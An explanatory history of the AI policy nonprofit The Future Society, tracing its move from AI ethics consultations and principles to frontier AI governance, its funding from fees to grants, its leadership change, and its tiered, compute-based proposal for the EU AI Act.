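# How The Future Society Moved from AI Ethics to Frontier AI Governance

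## Public debate and ethics principles, 2014 to 2021

The Future Society is a nonprofit organisation that works on AI policy in the United States and Europe. It began in 2014 at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and has called itself a think-and-do tank, meaning that its staff research policy and help carry it out through advice, conferences and projects. In its first seven years it ran public consultations, joined international expert groups and worked on ethical principles for AI. It now works mainly on the severe risks from the most powerful AI systems.

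A nonprofit of this kind neither builds AI nor makes law, so it can only have an effect through other people. A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the outcome it wants. For a policy group, the steps are usually that it holds an event or publishes a report, an official takes up the idea, the idea becomes a rule or standard, a company behaves differently because of it, and harm is reduced. The group controls only the first step. There is plenty of evidence for that step, such as participants, publications and meetings, but less for the later ones, so a count of outputs is little help in judging whether AI became safer.

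The outcome The Future Society wants has also changed. AI ethics deals with values such as fairness, privacy, transparency and inclusion in how people build and use AI. It usually concerns a particular application, such as a program that screens job applicants or a camera that recognises faces at an airport. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. People who work on frontier risk worry about what anyone could do with such a model, or what it could do on its own. The risks The Future Society now lists are offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lethal autonomous weapons, and dangers to children. The fields overlap, since autonomous weapons and children's safety would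 fit an ethics agenda just as well. But a policy group has to persuade different people in each field, because thousands of employers and vendors decide how hiring programs treat applicants, while only a few companies train frontier models.

### From a Harvard project to a nonprofit

Nicolas Miailhe started The Future Society at the Kennedy School in 2014 and ran it for about a decade, according to the OECD's biographical page on him. It became a nonprofit corporation in August 2016. It is a little unclear who else counts as a founder. Miailhe, Nicolas Economou and Cyrus Hodes write "when we founded The Future Society" in an article for the magazine *Diplomatic Courier*, but only Miailhe signs as co-founder. Economou, the head of the legal-technology company H5, signs as a director, and Hodes signs as a senior adviser. They say they founded it because a radical transformation of industry,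 cities and nations called for dialogue between governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

The AI work grew inside a programme called the AI Initiative, which Miailhe co-founded and Hodes directed. The mission, according to The Future Society's press release *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), was to "help build a future that preserves humanity while harnessing the upsides of technology". That wording was broad enough to cover both biased software and human extinction, and the leadership later replaced it with a narrower one.

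### The Global Civic Debate

The best-documented project of these years is the Global Civic Debate, an open consultation on how to govern AI. It ran for seven months on an online platform in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, alongside 21 online and in-person events. The Future Society's executive summary, *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), reports about 2,200 participants, 702 of whom wrote something. Participants submitted 1,291 written proposals and cast 2,074 votes. It also reports 70,390 page views, 2,525 "learning hours" and a social media reach of over 5.5 million.

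The summary reports "more than 3,300 contributions", almost certainly the sum of proposals and votes (3,365). Staff of The Future Society then proposed a workshop to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference on internet policy. Their submission, *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), described these contributions as more than 3,300 proposals for policy recommendations. If the figure does combine proposals and votes, well over half of the contributions were votes.

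Seventeen partners lent their names or help to the project. They included the engineers' association IEEE, the French data protection authority CNIL, the French newspaper *Les Echos*, the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the Tencent Research Institute in China, the British innovation foundation Nesta, and Economou's H5. Two more, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, work on threats to human survival, so the project involved people concerned about extreme risks from AI from the start.

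The Future Society planned to gather views from citizens and experts across several cultures, condense them into shared insights, and turn those insights into advice that governments could act on. It presented the result at the European Parliament on 26 September 2018 with Marietje Schaake, then a member of the parliament. In its invitation, The Future Society said it aimed to turn the insights into policy recommendations around the world.

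The first step was narrower than the word "global" suggests. Participants were self-selected, and the summary lists them as coming from China, the United States, Europe and Russia but does not break them down by country. Six years later, *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Berkman Klein Center paper by Tim Davies and others, still found that few sets of AI principles had come out of truly global and inclusive dialogue.

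The second step is harder to check, because The Future Society "curated" the insights and the summary doesn't explain how 1,291 proposals became seven points. There are signs that some of the content came from the organisers. Gundersen's *The Rise of AI and the Need for Global Governance* reports a January talk that Miailhe gave at the Harvard Global Health Institute, apparently while the debate was still running. Miailhe defined AI as a "big data-driven, machine learning-centric, complex socio-technical" system running on powerful computers, and the debate's first insight has almost the same definition. He also called for an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a proposal that later appeared under the debate's first recommendation. Miailhe may have picked up both ideas from the participants, but it seems at least as likely that the debate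 gathered support for ideas its organisers already held.

The recommendations fell into four groups:

- Better knowledge for policymakers. This group contained the intergovernmental panel, in which scientists would assess AI regularly and give governments an agreed base of facts. It also contained an "AI4SDGs Center" to apply the panel's advice in projects that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and a move from rivalry to cooperation between the United States and China.
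- Global governance through technical standards, ethical guidelines and codes of conduct. The Future Society also suggested exploring treaties on data flows, autonomous drones and lethal autonomous weapons, and bringing film artists into policy discussions because of their influence on the public.
- Representative and secure data. The main proposal was a regulated global exchange on which organisations could trade data, with blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant ledger) to secure data at its source.
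- Measures against unemployment, among them financial modelling of new social safety nets, lifelong training paid for by new partnerships between employers, unions and government, and changes to national education.

The organisation had also brought business leaders from the United States and China together at Half Moon Bay, California. Economou and his co-authors argued that no international framework could succeed without these two countries, the largest investors in AI.

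The last two of the summary's seven insights address loss of control and superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. The sixth concerns "anxieties over loss of human safety, control, or major failures", and the seventh concerns what becomes of humanity as machine intelligence moves "toward general or super intelligence". The Future Society treated fear of removing humans from the chain of command partly as a "roadblock" to public acceptance of AI, and it called for "a discussion" about humanity's role in response to superintelligence. Neither subject appears in the headings of the four recommendations, and the nearest concrete measure is the possible treaty on autonomous weapons. An outside account of the full report, *Diplomatic Courier*'s *The Future of AI Governance*, would address AI that gains too much power by holding people accountable and keeping doctors and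 judges in charge of the final decision. That protects a patient or a defendant from a bad application, but it doesn't address a developer that trains a system nobody can control.

### From citizens to institutions

Officials and international bodies became increasingly involved in the work from 2018 on. On 10 February 2018, the United Arab Emirates hosted the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable in Dubai, under its Minister of State for AI, Omar bin Sultan Al Olama. The Future Society helped to organise the meeting, which was closed to the public. Almost 100 people from over 20 countries attended, and Futurism reported that the guests included representatives of the IEEE, the OECD, the UN, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook. The meeting produced a report and an action plan for the minister.

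The Future Society's workshop text for the Internet Governance Forum gives its fullest case for governments to work together on AI. Companies and countries are racing to develop AI, and each has a reason to cut ethical and safety standards if others might do so first. Rules also differ between countries, and one that wants fast growth will accept risks that European regulators would not. Without coordination, the result could be a "race to the ethical bottom". The text proposes combining soft law, such as codes of conduct and technical standards, with hard law, meaning binding regulation, so the organisation never favoured voluntary principles alone. It proposes both because they work at different speeds and involve different people.

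A second roundtable, held in Dubai on 10 February 2019, brought together 250 experts, according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*. The organisers wanted to move from general insights to advice that the Emirates and other governments could implement, so they drafted background papers and planned two rounds of calls with the experts beforehand. Javier Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached the programme to his report on the trip. One of its fourteen topics was how to govern the development of artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Participants could spend the whole day on other topics, as he did. His four sessions dealt with technical standards, the use of AI in government, education, and infrastructure for civil drones. In the last, he suggested that drone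 operators might pay licence fees, as telephone companies pay for radio spectrum.

The roundtable had a more consequential neighbour. On 8 and 9 February, in the same hotel, an expert group of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, finished its draft of principles for AI. The group had started in 2018 and met four times. Its text became the basis of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI that governments agreed between themselves. It has five principles:

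1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, and the leaders of the G20 countries welcomed principles drawn from it the following month.

Miailhe's membership in the OECD expert group was The Future Society's closest connection in these years to an influential text. Outsiders cannot tell how much he changed in it. The OECD lists more than 50 members, and he was one of thirteen invited experts, alongside people from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. Hodes was also a member, but he represented the United Arab Emirates as an adviser to its AI minister.

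In November 2019, The Future Society and partners including UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, presented the AI Civic Forum at the Paris Peace Forum. It aimed to teach people about AI, collect local views on its ethics, and write principles together with the public. The Future Society announced that the first consultation would "directly feed into" the standard on AI ethics that UNESCO was about to draft. The earlier Civic Debate had also gathered the public's views, but without a named recipient or a specific document for them to inform.

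The Future Society's effort to give citizens a say in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics only partly succeeded. The AI Civic Forum held a pilot session, and The Future Society ran an online workshop on AI and education for the UNESCO text. But two Montréal research groups, Mila and Algora Lab, conducted the main public deliberation in the summer of 2020, with about 50 sessions and 611 participants from 54 countries, according to the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

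Its remaining institutional work was closer to consultancy. The organisation published a report with the World Bank on AI policy and regulation, and mapped the risks and opportunities along AI supply chains for the OECD. It also supported the working groups on responsible AI and pandemic response at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that grew out of a French and Canadian plan for an international panel. Miailhe represented civil society on the partnership's steering committee and co-led its committee on climate action and biodiversity, according to his OECD profile, *Nicolas Miailhe*. The partnership resembled the panel he had called for in 2018, but the resemblance is not evidence that he caused it. In 2019 the organisation also held the first Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law that it still runs.

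### The trust-gap survey

The Future Society's ethics research included a survey with the accounting and consulting firm EY, published in EY's *Bridging AI's trust gaps* (2020). In late 2019 and early 2020, the two organisations questioned 71 policymakers and 284 companies in 55 countries. "Policymakers" included legislators, regulators and the policy experts who influence them.

The researchers chose twelve uses of AI, including hiring software, self-driving cars, police surveillance and voice assistants in the home, and eleven ethical principles taken from interviews and existing guidelines. Respondents saw only the uses they knew about. For each use, they ranked the five principles they considered most important. First place earned five points and fifth place earned one, and the researchers averaged the points to score each principle for each use.

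Policymakers' answers clustered on one or two principles for each use of AI, much more than companies' answers did. For facial recognition at airport, hotel and bank check-ins, policymakers put fairness and privacy far ahead of the other principles, while companies spread their points almost evenly. EY and The Future Society concluded that policymakers had a clear ethical vision and companies did not. They also concluded that companies were focusing on issues the law already covered, such as privacy and cybersecurity, instead of newer ones such as explainability.

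Some of these findings are weaker than they look. Companies ranked privacy first in seven of the twelve uses and policymakers in only two, but the two groups put it in their top three about equally often, policymakers in eleven uses and companies in ten. Companies put "safety and security" in the top three more than twice as often as policymakers did, but the researchers conceded that the word "cybersecurity" in the label may have drawn companies to it. An average of 25 policymakers answered for each use, so a few people could change a ranking.

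The answers on trust are clearer. Among companies, 59% agreed that firms invest in ethical AI even when it lowers profits, compared with 21% of policymakers. The same share of companies thought self-regulation was better than government regulation, while 63% of policymakers disagreed. The private sector was expected to lead any shared framework by 38% of companies but only 6% of policymakers. Two-thirds of policymakers also thought that regulators did not understand the technology and its business problems.

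The proposed remedy was to consult more, combine binding rules with industry standards and company codes, and give independent third parties a role, possibly certifying AI products much as a Fairtrade label certifies coffee. Third-party involvement may be a good idea, but EY sells assurance services and The Future Society sat between governments and industry, so each stood to gain from it.

Only one of the survey's eleven principles, "precaution", covered the need to anticipate "catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced AI. Respondents had to weigh it against privacy and fairness for applications such as a voice assistant or a pricing algorithm, where few people would rank human survival near the top. Because the survey was built around applications, it was unlikely to reveal much concern about frontier AI, even among people who felt it.

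### Principles, trust and enforcement

The projects of these years share a theory of change. If people from many countries and sectors agree on principles, governments and companies will adopt them, which will make AI more trustworthy. The public will then trust AI and share in its benefits. By 2020 The Future Society described its mission as advancing the "responsible adoption" of AI, and public trust served that end. The Civic Debate summary argues for trust on the grounds that AI's full benefits depend on citizens using it consistently. But trust alone doesn't make a system safer, and if people trust a dangerous product, more of them will use it. The safety has to come from developers following the agreed principles.

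Critics of AI ethics usually attack that link. A company can endorse a principle that nobody enforces and carry on as before, and firms that do so gain an advantage in the competitive race that The Future Society had described in 2018. By mid-2020 there were more than 100 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Yet EY's *How can building trust in AI accelerate your transformation*, a companion article to the survey, observed that the industry had long promised to regulate itself and that verifiable progress was lacking. Even the OECD's recommendations are not law. They carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will try to implement them, as JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains, but no regulator can fine a company for breaking one.

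Defenders reply that soft law can become hard law later, and the OECD principles are their best example. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws, frameworks or guidance. The principles now have 47 adherents, including governments and other parties. The law firm White & Case notes that the definition in the EU's AI Act builds on the OECD's but is not identical to it. A definition decides which products a law covers, and companies that sell across borders would otherwise face a different one in every country.

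The reply is right that a voluntary text can shape a binding one, which is more than the critics concede. But a shared definition imposes no duties, and the duties in the AI Act came out of a separate legislative fight. Little of the credit belongs to The Future Society either, because Juárez Mojica and the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik moderated the subgroup that drafted the original definition, and the OECD rewrote it in 2023. In 2024 the OECD also revised the principles, partly to make sure that people can override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm.

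## A new mission, new leadership and new money, 2021 to 2024

In 2020 The Future Society wanted governments and companies to adopt AI responsibly. By 2024 its main concern was the few companies that build the most capable models, and what they do before anyone else can use those models. In between, it rewrote its mission, changed its chief executive and raised far more money, nearly all from gifts and grants.

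### From "responsible adoption" to "align"

EY, which had co-published the trust survey, profiled the organization around 2020 in *The Future Society Future Society*. The profile describes the older mission as the "responsible adoption" of AI and other emerging technologies for humanity's benefit. People adopt technology that others have built, so this mission was naturally aimed at buyers of AI systems, such as banks, hospitals and ministries. The profile also mentions consulting services and an interest in both short-term and longer-term issues.

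Two undated descriptions are vaguer about the goal. On the jobs site Idealist, The Future Society hoped to shape AI governance for "beneficial impact". In a speaker's profile for an OECD event, it wanted to "operationalize" AI governance, which means turning principles into working rules and procedures. Another OECD profile lists the organization's subjects as global governance, the rule of law and "Responsible AI for Development".

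The wording of the mission changed most in *TFS*, a listing on the recruitment site Impactpool. The Future Society says there that its mission is to "align" AI "through better governance" and that "as of 2023" it focuses on the research and development of advanced AI systems. It no longer mentions "adoption", other emerging technologies or consulting services. It describes its work as developing ways of governing AI, advocating for them and helping to put them into practice.

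The organisation has kept that mission since. The Future Society's *Press Room* (2026) repeats it and lists European AI governance, international AI governance and AI security policy as areas of work. The rule of law was one of three themes in the Impactpool text but is no longer a separate area, although the Athens Roundtable continues. In a newer listing, Idealist's *The Future Society*, the organisation offers to help governments act early on security and deal with "catastrophic" risks. Its current description of itself also mentions autonomous agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

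The mission description on the organisation's 2024 tax form, as reproduced in Kindora's *FUTURE SOCIETY INC*, has none of this language. The stated mission is to hold panels, talks, workshops and debates and to produce research. A tax form is not meant to set out a strategy, but the wording suggests that the organisation's activities changed less than their purpose.

### What aligning AI through governance means

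Among AI researchers, alignment usually means technical work on the model itself, such as having people rate its answers and then training it to give the kind they prefer. The Future Society instead tries to change the rules and institutions around developers, so that they have a reason to do that work, test whether it succeeded and hold back models that fail.

This route is less direct, because a law can require a company to test a model for dangerous behaviour but cannot supply a reliable test. If the technical methods are poor, a company can obey the law and still release an unsafe system. Governance can still slow a release or make a company pay for better research, including at companies that would do neither voluntarily.

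The Future Society announced a "strategic refocus" around May 2022, judging by the date of the images it posted with the announcement. OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year later, so public excitement over chatbots cannot have started the change, though it probably made the new mission easier to explain.

A year later, Miailhe explained his thinking in *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe* (Mac Donald, 2023), published by a Canadian research network on philanthropy. He argued that even the designers of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could not explain precisely how it worked, and that regulators understood it less still. The Future Society therefore looked at how companies research and develop AI as well as how they deploy it. He wanted audits, evaluations and certification to cover the algorithms, the data, the documentation and the competence of the people involved. His other reason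 for looking at development was that companies were putting larger and less interpretable models into search engines and social media faster than governments could build institutions to deal with them, so regulation had to anticipate the technology.

The argument supports examining development, but it does not make the auditor's job easier, because an auditor who cannot interpret a finished model cannot interpret a half-trained one either. During development, an auditor can still check the record of which data the company used, which tests it ran, and what it did about the results.

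Miailhe also acknowledged that regulators had handled simpler problems badly. Experts had known for years roughly how to improve cybersecurity, yet criminals still hacked hospitals. Five years after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, he thought the authorities had too few investigators to monitor Google, Facebook and hundreds of smaller organisations, and that companies could seek out a lenient regulator. He expected AI to be much harder to regulate. These are good reasons to doubt that rules alone will align AI, and they explain why he placed so much emphasis on training public servants, judges and members of parliament.

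### How a think-and-do tank works

The Future Society's model goes beyond publishing papers, where an ordinary think tank can stop. Its staff research a problem, then bring together the people who would have to act on it, both to test their ideas and to win support. They then advise a government or international body on the text of its policy. Finally, they help carry out the policy, for example by training officials or designing a procedure.

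The Future Society's work on national AI strategies followed this pattern. Its staff presented work on Rwanda's strategy in 2020. In 2022 it reported on workshops with interested groups in Tunisia and Ghana, and it held another across Ghana's ministries. A workshop across ministries lets officials learn what other ministries want before the government commits itself, and lets advisers learn which proposals have no chance. For the last step, The Future Society launched an online course on AI and the rule of law in December 2021.

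The model gives the organisation more chances to influence a decision than a report alone would. It also makes independence harder to judge. An adviser who helped write a strategy has some stake in calling it a success, and one who depends on clients' fees, as The Future Society did for a time, has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

### From fees to grants

The figures below come from The Future Society's annual US tax filings, as listed in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*. "Gifts and grants" can include money from governments as well as foundations and individuals. "Fees" are payments for services, such as advisory work. The small remainder is mostly investment income.

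| Year | Revenue | Gifts and grants | Fees | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $167,015 | 57.7% | 42.3% | $231,749 |
| 2019 | $469,326 | 33.3% | 66.7% | $511,683 |
| 2020 | $951,298 | 94.1% | 5.9% | $838,001 |
| 2021 | $755,388 | 84.2% | 15.8% | $725,188 |
| 2022 | $2,090,712 | 89.4% | 9.6% | $1,075,832 |
| 2023 | $2,173,381 | 96.9% | 3.0% | $1,193,671 |
| 2024 | $3,406,697 | 95.8% | 1.2% | $1,927,009 |

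The Future Society had stopped relying mainly on fees by 2020, two years before the refocus, so the new mission did not cause the move to grants. Grants may have helped make that mission possible, though. A ministry will pay for advice on its AI strategy, but it is much harder to find a client who will pay for the view that a few foreign companies need stricter rules.

Fees rose to $201,124 in 2022, the highest since 2019, then dropped to $65,000 in 2023 and $40,000 in 2024. That fits an organisation finishing its contracts while it turned to other work, although the tax figures do not show who the clients were.

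Gifts and grants almost tripled in 2022, from $636,227 to $1,869,538. Spending grew more slowly, and the organisation saved the difference. At the end of 2021, its net assets of $156,416 would have covered less than three months of spending at that year's rate. By the end of 2024 it had $3.6 million, enough to cover almost two years, so it could turn down a contract or lose a donor without closing.

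### Who gives the money

The names of the donors are harder to establish. Kindora, a database built on the grants that American foundations report, lists these:

- Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $1.8 million in two grants
- Future of Life Institute, $155,000 in two grants
- Vanguard Charitable, $126,000
- Founders Pledge, $47,000
- Fathom, $20,000
- Jain Family Institute, $10,000

Kindora gives no years for these grants. It reports a total of $4.5 million from five funders, but its list has six funders and adds up to about $2.2 million. Even if all the listed grants arrived between 2021 and 2024, they would be little more than a quarter of the gifts and grants The Future Society received in those years. Such records leave out governments, foreign foundations and people who give directly.

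About nine-tenths of the listed money came through Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which both host donor-advised funds. A donor pays into an account at the host charity and later recommends where the money should go, and the public record shows the host's name instead of the donor's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants to groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival, uses the Silicon Valley foundation. It began with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, so some of the $1.8 million may have been his, but many other donors use the same host.

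In 2026 the fund recommended $42,000 for The Future Society from Tallinn, with another $150,000 listed separately, and $277,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together that is about a seventh of the organisation's 2024 revenue, but less than 1% of the money in that grant round.

Critics of AI policy groups often say that a few rich donors who worry about extreme risks fund much of the field, and so decide which dangers officials hear about. Miailhe made a similar criticism of philanthropy in general, telling Mac Donald that philanthropists are not elected and that their money "does not come without strings attached". He added that many fortunes come from markets where the winner takes nearly everything, and that donors should face questions about this even when they give generously. His cautionary example was OpenAI, which claimed that a nonprofit ultimately governed it.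 He did not criticize The Future Society's own donors in this way.

He defended philanthropy on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Government departments rarely innovate well, and companies under pressure to race ahead cannot be trusted to design their own oversight. Private donors often attach fewer conditions than other funders, so a nonprofit can take risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process partly supports his argument. A regularly changing group of independent assessors recommends the grants and may depart from the donors' priorities. The 2026 money was for general support, so The Future Society can spend it on any part of its work.

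None of this refutes the criticism, because donors can shape a field without giving instructions. If funds for long-term survival pay for work on catastrophic risk, groups that do such work will grow and others will shrink or change their subject. The Future Society's income jumped in the year it refocused. It could have changed its focus to attract funding, or donors could have rewarded a decision it had already made, and annual totals are not detailed enough to distinguish the two.

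### From Miailhe to Moës

Miailhe ran the organisation until December 2023, and Nicolas Moës, previously its director of EU AI governance, became executive director in March 2024. Moës earned $99,407 in 2023 and, according to ProPublica, $163,600 in 2024. Miailhe's pay fell from $150,000 to $19,000 over the same period, though the 2024 filing still lists him as president and co-founder.

Miailhe had spent 15 years in the technology industry, working on industrial cooperation and technology transfer between countries, before he went to Harvard. Moës is an economist who specialised in the effects of general-purpose AI on geopolitics, the economy and industry, according to the OECD's profile *Nicolas Moës*. He followed the drafting of the AI Act and represented Belgium on the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI. When he was appointed, he already worked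 on the models and the law that now mattered most to the organisation.

But the new mission came first, under Miailhe. The board also hardly changed at the handover. Simon Mueller and the computer scientist De Kai appear in every full tax filing from 2019 to 2024. The new priorities are clearer in the staff list, where Niki Iliadis went from director of AI and the rule of law in 2023 to director of global AI governance in 2024.

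### How old is the concern with advanced AI?

The Future Society says it has been concerned with artificial general intelligence since 2014. By this account, the events of 2022 and 2023 marked a return to its original concern rather than the adoption of a new one.

There is some evidence for that. Miailhe told Mac Donald that he founded the organisation because he was preoccupied with advances in AI and the lack of governance for them, and that his years in industry had shown him the path towards more powerful systems. But he said this in 2023, when it suited the new mission. The evidence from earlier years is better. The Global Civic Debate covered superintelligence, and in 2018 The Future Society reported on an event called "Human-level AI". In early 2020 Moës appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about AI alignment, in an episode on why current AI policy mattered in the long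 term.

All of this dates from 2017 or later, and the organisation did a great deal of other work. Its posts from 2016 are about cities, with events in Quito and Paris. Later posts cover AI in banking, education ministries, the Sustainable Development Goals, the response to COVID-19 and a project that used AI against modern slavery. An organisation whose main worry was artificial general intelligence might have taken on some of these projects to earn money or gain influence, but it is unlikely to have taken on so many. InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*, an outside profile from Miailhe's presidency, quotes the new mission but still describes the group as focused on AI and the rule of law.

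The Future Society was already interested in advanced AI before the refocus, which made it the priority. Before 2022 it was one subject among many, and people at the organisation could care about it without turning down contracts on other subjects. Afterwards, advanced AI determined which work the organisation took on and what it hired directors to do.

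## Brussels and the rules for general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed a law on AI in April 2021, and the EU adopted it three years later as the AI Act. Unlike the principles The Future Society had worked on until then, the law would be binding on companies. The Future Society was small, with revenue of about $750,000 in 2021, but it could still hope to influence the text because the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend the Commission's drafts. This gives outsiders with technical knowledge several chances to be heard.

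The law also applies to companies outside Europe if they put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati are senior associates at The Future Society. The United States had no comparable federal law, so an American developer of frontier AI could face stricter rules from Brussels than from Washington.

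The Commission's draft also had no category for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, placing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as decisions about access to education, and leaving most others alone, but a general-purpose model has no particular use. ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Future Society had been researching general-purpose AI since about 2021, so it had a proposal ready when legislators needed one.

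### The Brussels effect

European rules sometimes spread beyond Europe without any treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, and the EU's data protection law is the usual example. Many multinational firms applied its standards to their customers elsewhere, and many governments passed similar laws.

The first of these routes, through companies, looks promising for frontier AI. Training a large model is expensive, and a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If EU rules lead it to test that model for dangerous abilities, users in Brazil benefit too. The developer can still avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it then loses that market.

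The second route, through other governments, has become harder. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, written to inform American policymakers, noted that the EU's testing requirements fitted well with reporting rules the United States already had. Those rules rested on an executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Charles Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for online services. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own models, trained on their own languages. Some people in French and German industry and government also think the AI Act burdens start-ups too much, and this criticism from within the EU makes it harder to persuade other countries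 to adopt similar laws.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) offers a more hopeful view, recommending the open process behind the EU's code as a model for other governments, but it doesn't show that they have learned from Brussels. On this evidence, The Future Society had good grounds to expect the law to affect American companies, but much weaker grounds to expect other parliaments to copy it.

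### The blueprint of September 2023

The Future Society published its main proposal, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, on 27 September 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text. It identified seven challenges that arise mostly with general-purpose and generative AI, ranging from generalisation (one model can do many things) to misuse and the concentration of power. It proposed sorting models into tiers, with more requirements for those that could do more harm.

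The blueprint first separates models from systems. A model is the trained program, and a generative AI system is a product built on one, such as a chatbot or an image generator. If a law treats the two as the same, a start-up that builds an app on another company's model could end up with the duties of the company that trained the model.

| Tier | Providers in 2023 | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Type-II models, the cutting edge | about 10 | The full list |
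| Type-I models, other general-purpose models | about 14, including 6 that also made Type-II models | Part of the list |
| Generative AI systems | more than 400 | A smaller part |

Allowing for the overlap, only about 18 companies would have had duties as model makers. This also made the design politically appealing, since the strictest rules would fall on about ten companies and hardly touch the hundreds of smaller firms that legislators wanted to protect.

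The Future Society separated the tiers by how general a model's capabilities are, because it found that generality predicts risk quite well. Generality is hard to measure, so the organization proposed using training compute as a stand-in until someone developed a better metric. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company has this figure in its own records. It can also predict the figure before training starts, because compute is a large part of the cost.

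A common approximation shows how the measure works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

- A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
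- A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training the smaller model takes a little under two-thirds of that amount, and training the larger one takes almost four times that amount. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, so the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

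### The blueprint and the law

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours in which general-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects. The agreement has much in common with the blueprint.

| | Blueprint | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Treated separately | Defined separately |
| Tiers | Two for models, one for generative AI systems | Two for models; generative AI has transparency duties but no tier of its own |
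| Test for the top tier | Generality of capabilities | "High-impact capabilities" |
| Stand-in measure | Training compute, until a better metric exists | A presumption above 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission can change |
| Duties for other models | Part of the full list | Technical documentation and a public summary of the training data, among others |
| Duties for the top tier | The full list | The same, plus evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
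| Oversight | Extra measures for enforcement, open-source models and the value chain | A new AI Office in the Commission, with a panel of independent experts |

The two texts match most closely on compute, which both use as a provisional proxy. The clearest difference is that legislators dropped generative AI as a separate category.

This resemblance is weak evidence that The Future Society influenced the law, because others were also proposing tiers. The think tank Bruegel, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, suggested much lighter duties for models that were not "systemically important", and pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which already scales duties to a company's size. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the final compromise to the Parliament's text, the structure the member states preferred, proposals from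 the Spanish presidency and two earlier EU laws on digital companies. The Future Society may have helped negotiators see why compute was a usable measure, but the fact that it published a matching document ten weeks before the deal does not show that it did.

The organisation then campaigned for the Act's approval. *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) praised the testing and cybersecurity duties for the largest models, the AI Office and the expert panel, and warned that a new law would take at least two more years. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, so the organisation's support probably made little difference at that stage.

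### Is compute a measure of risk?

Google opposed compute thresholds in its October 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that more compute means more capability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and all three keep changing. Small models such as Mistral 7B already performed surprisingly well, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. Google also argued that a threshold would treat two models with equal compute alike, even if only one had been carefully tested and was therefore much safer. It wanted regulators to test what models can do, as they crash-test cars, and to leave the details to voluntary codes.

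The example of the two models does not address the purpose of the threshold, which is to determine who must run the tests rather than to predict their results. A regulator would want to examine precisely the model that has not been tested. Performance tests are less easily used to select models, because someone has to decide which models to test first, and Google conceded that such tests were "not commonly established or defined". The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that is otherwise critical of the Act, calls the threshold imperfect but the best method currently available.

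Google was right, however, that a threshold can miss small but dangerous models, and this will matter more as training methods improve. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and place a model in the top tier on other grounds, but that only works if the AI Office notices the model.

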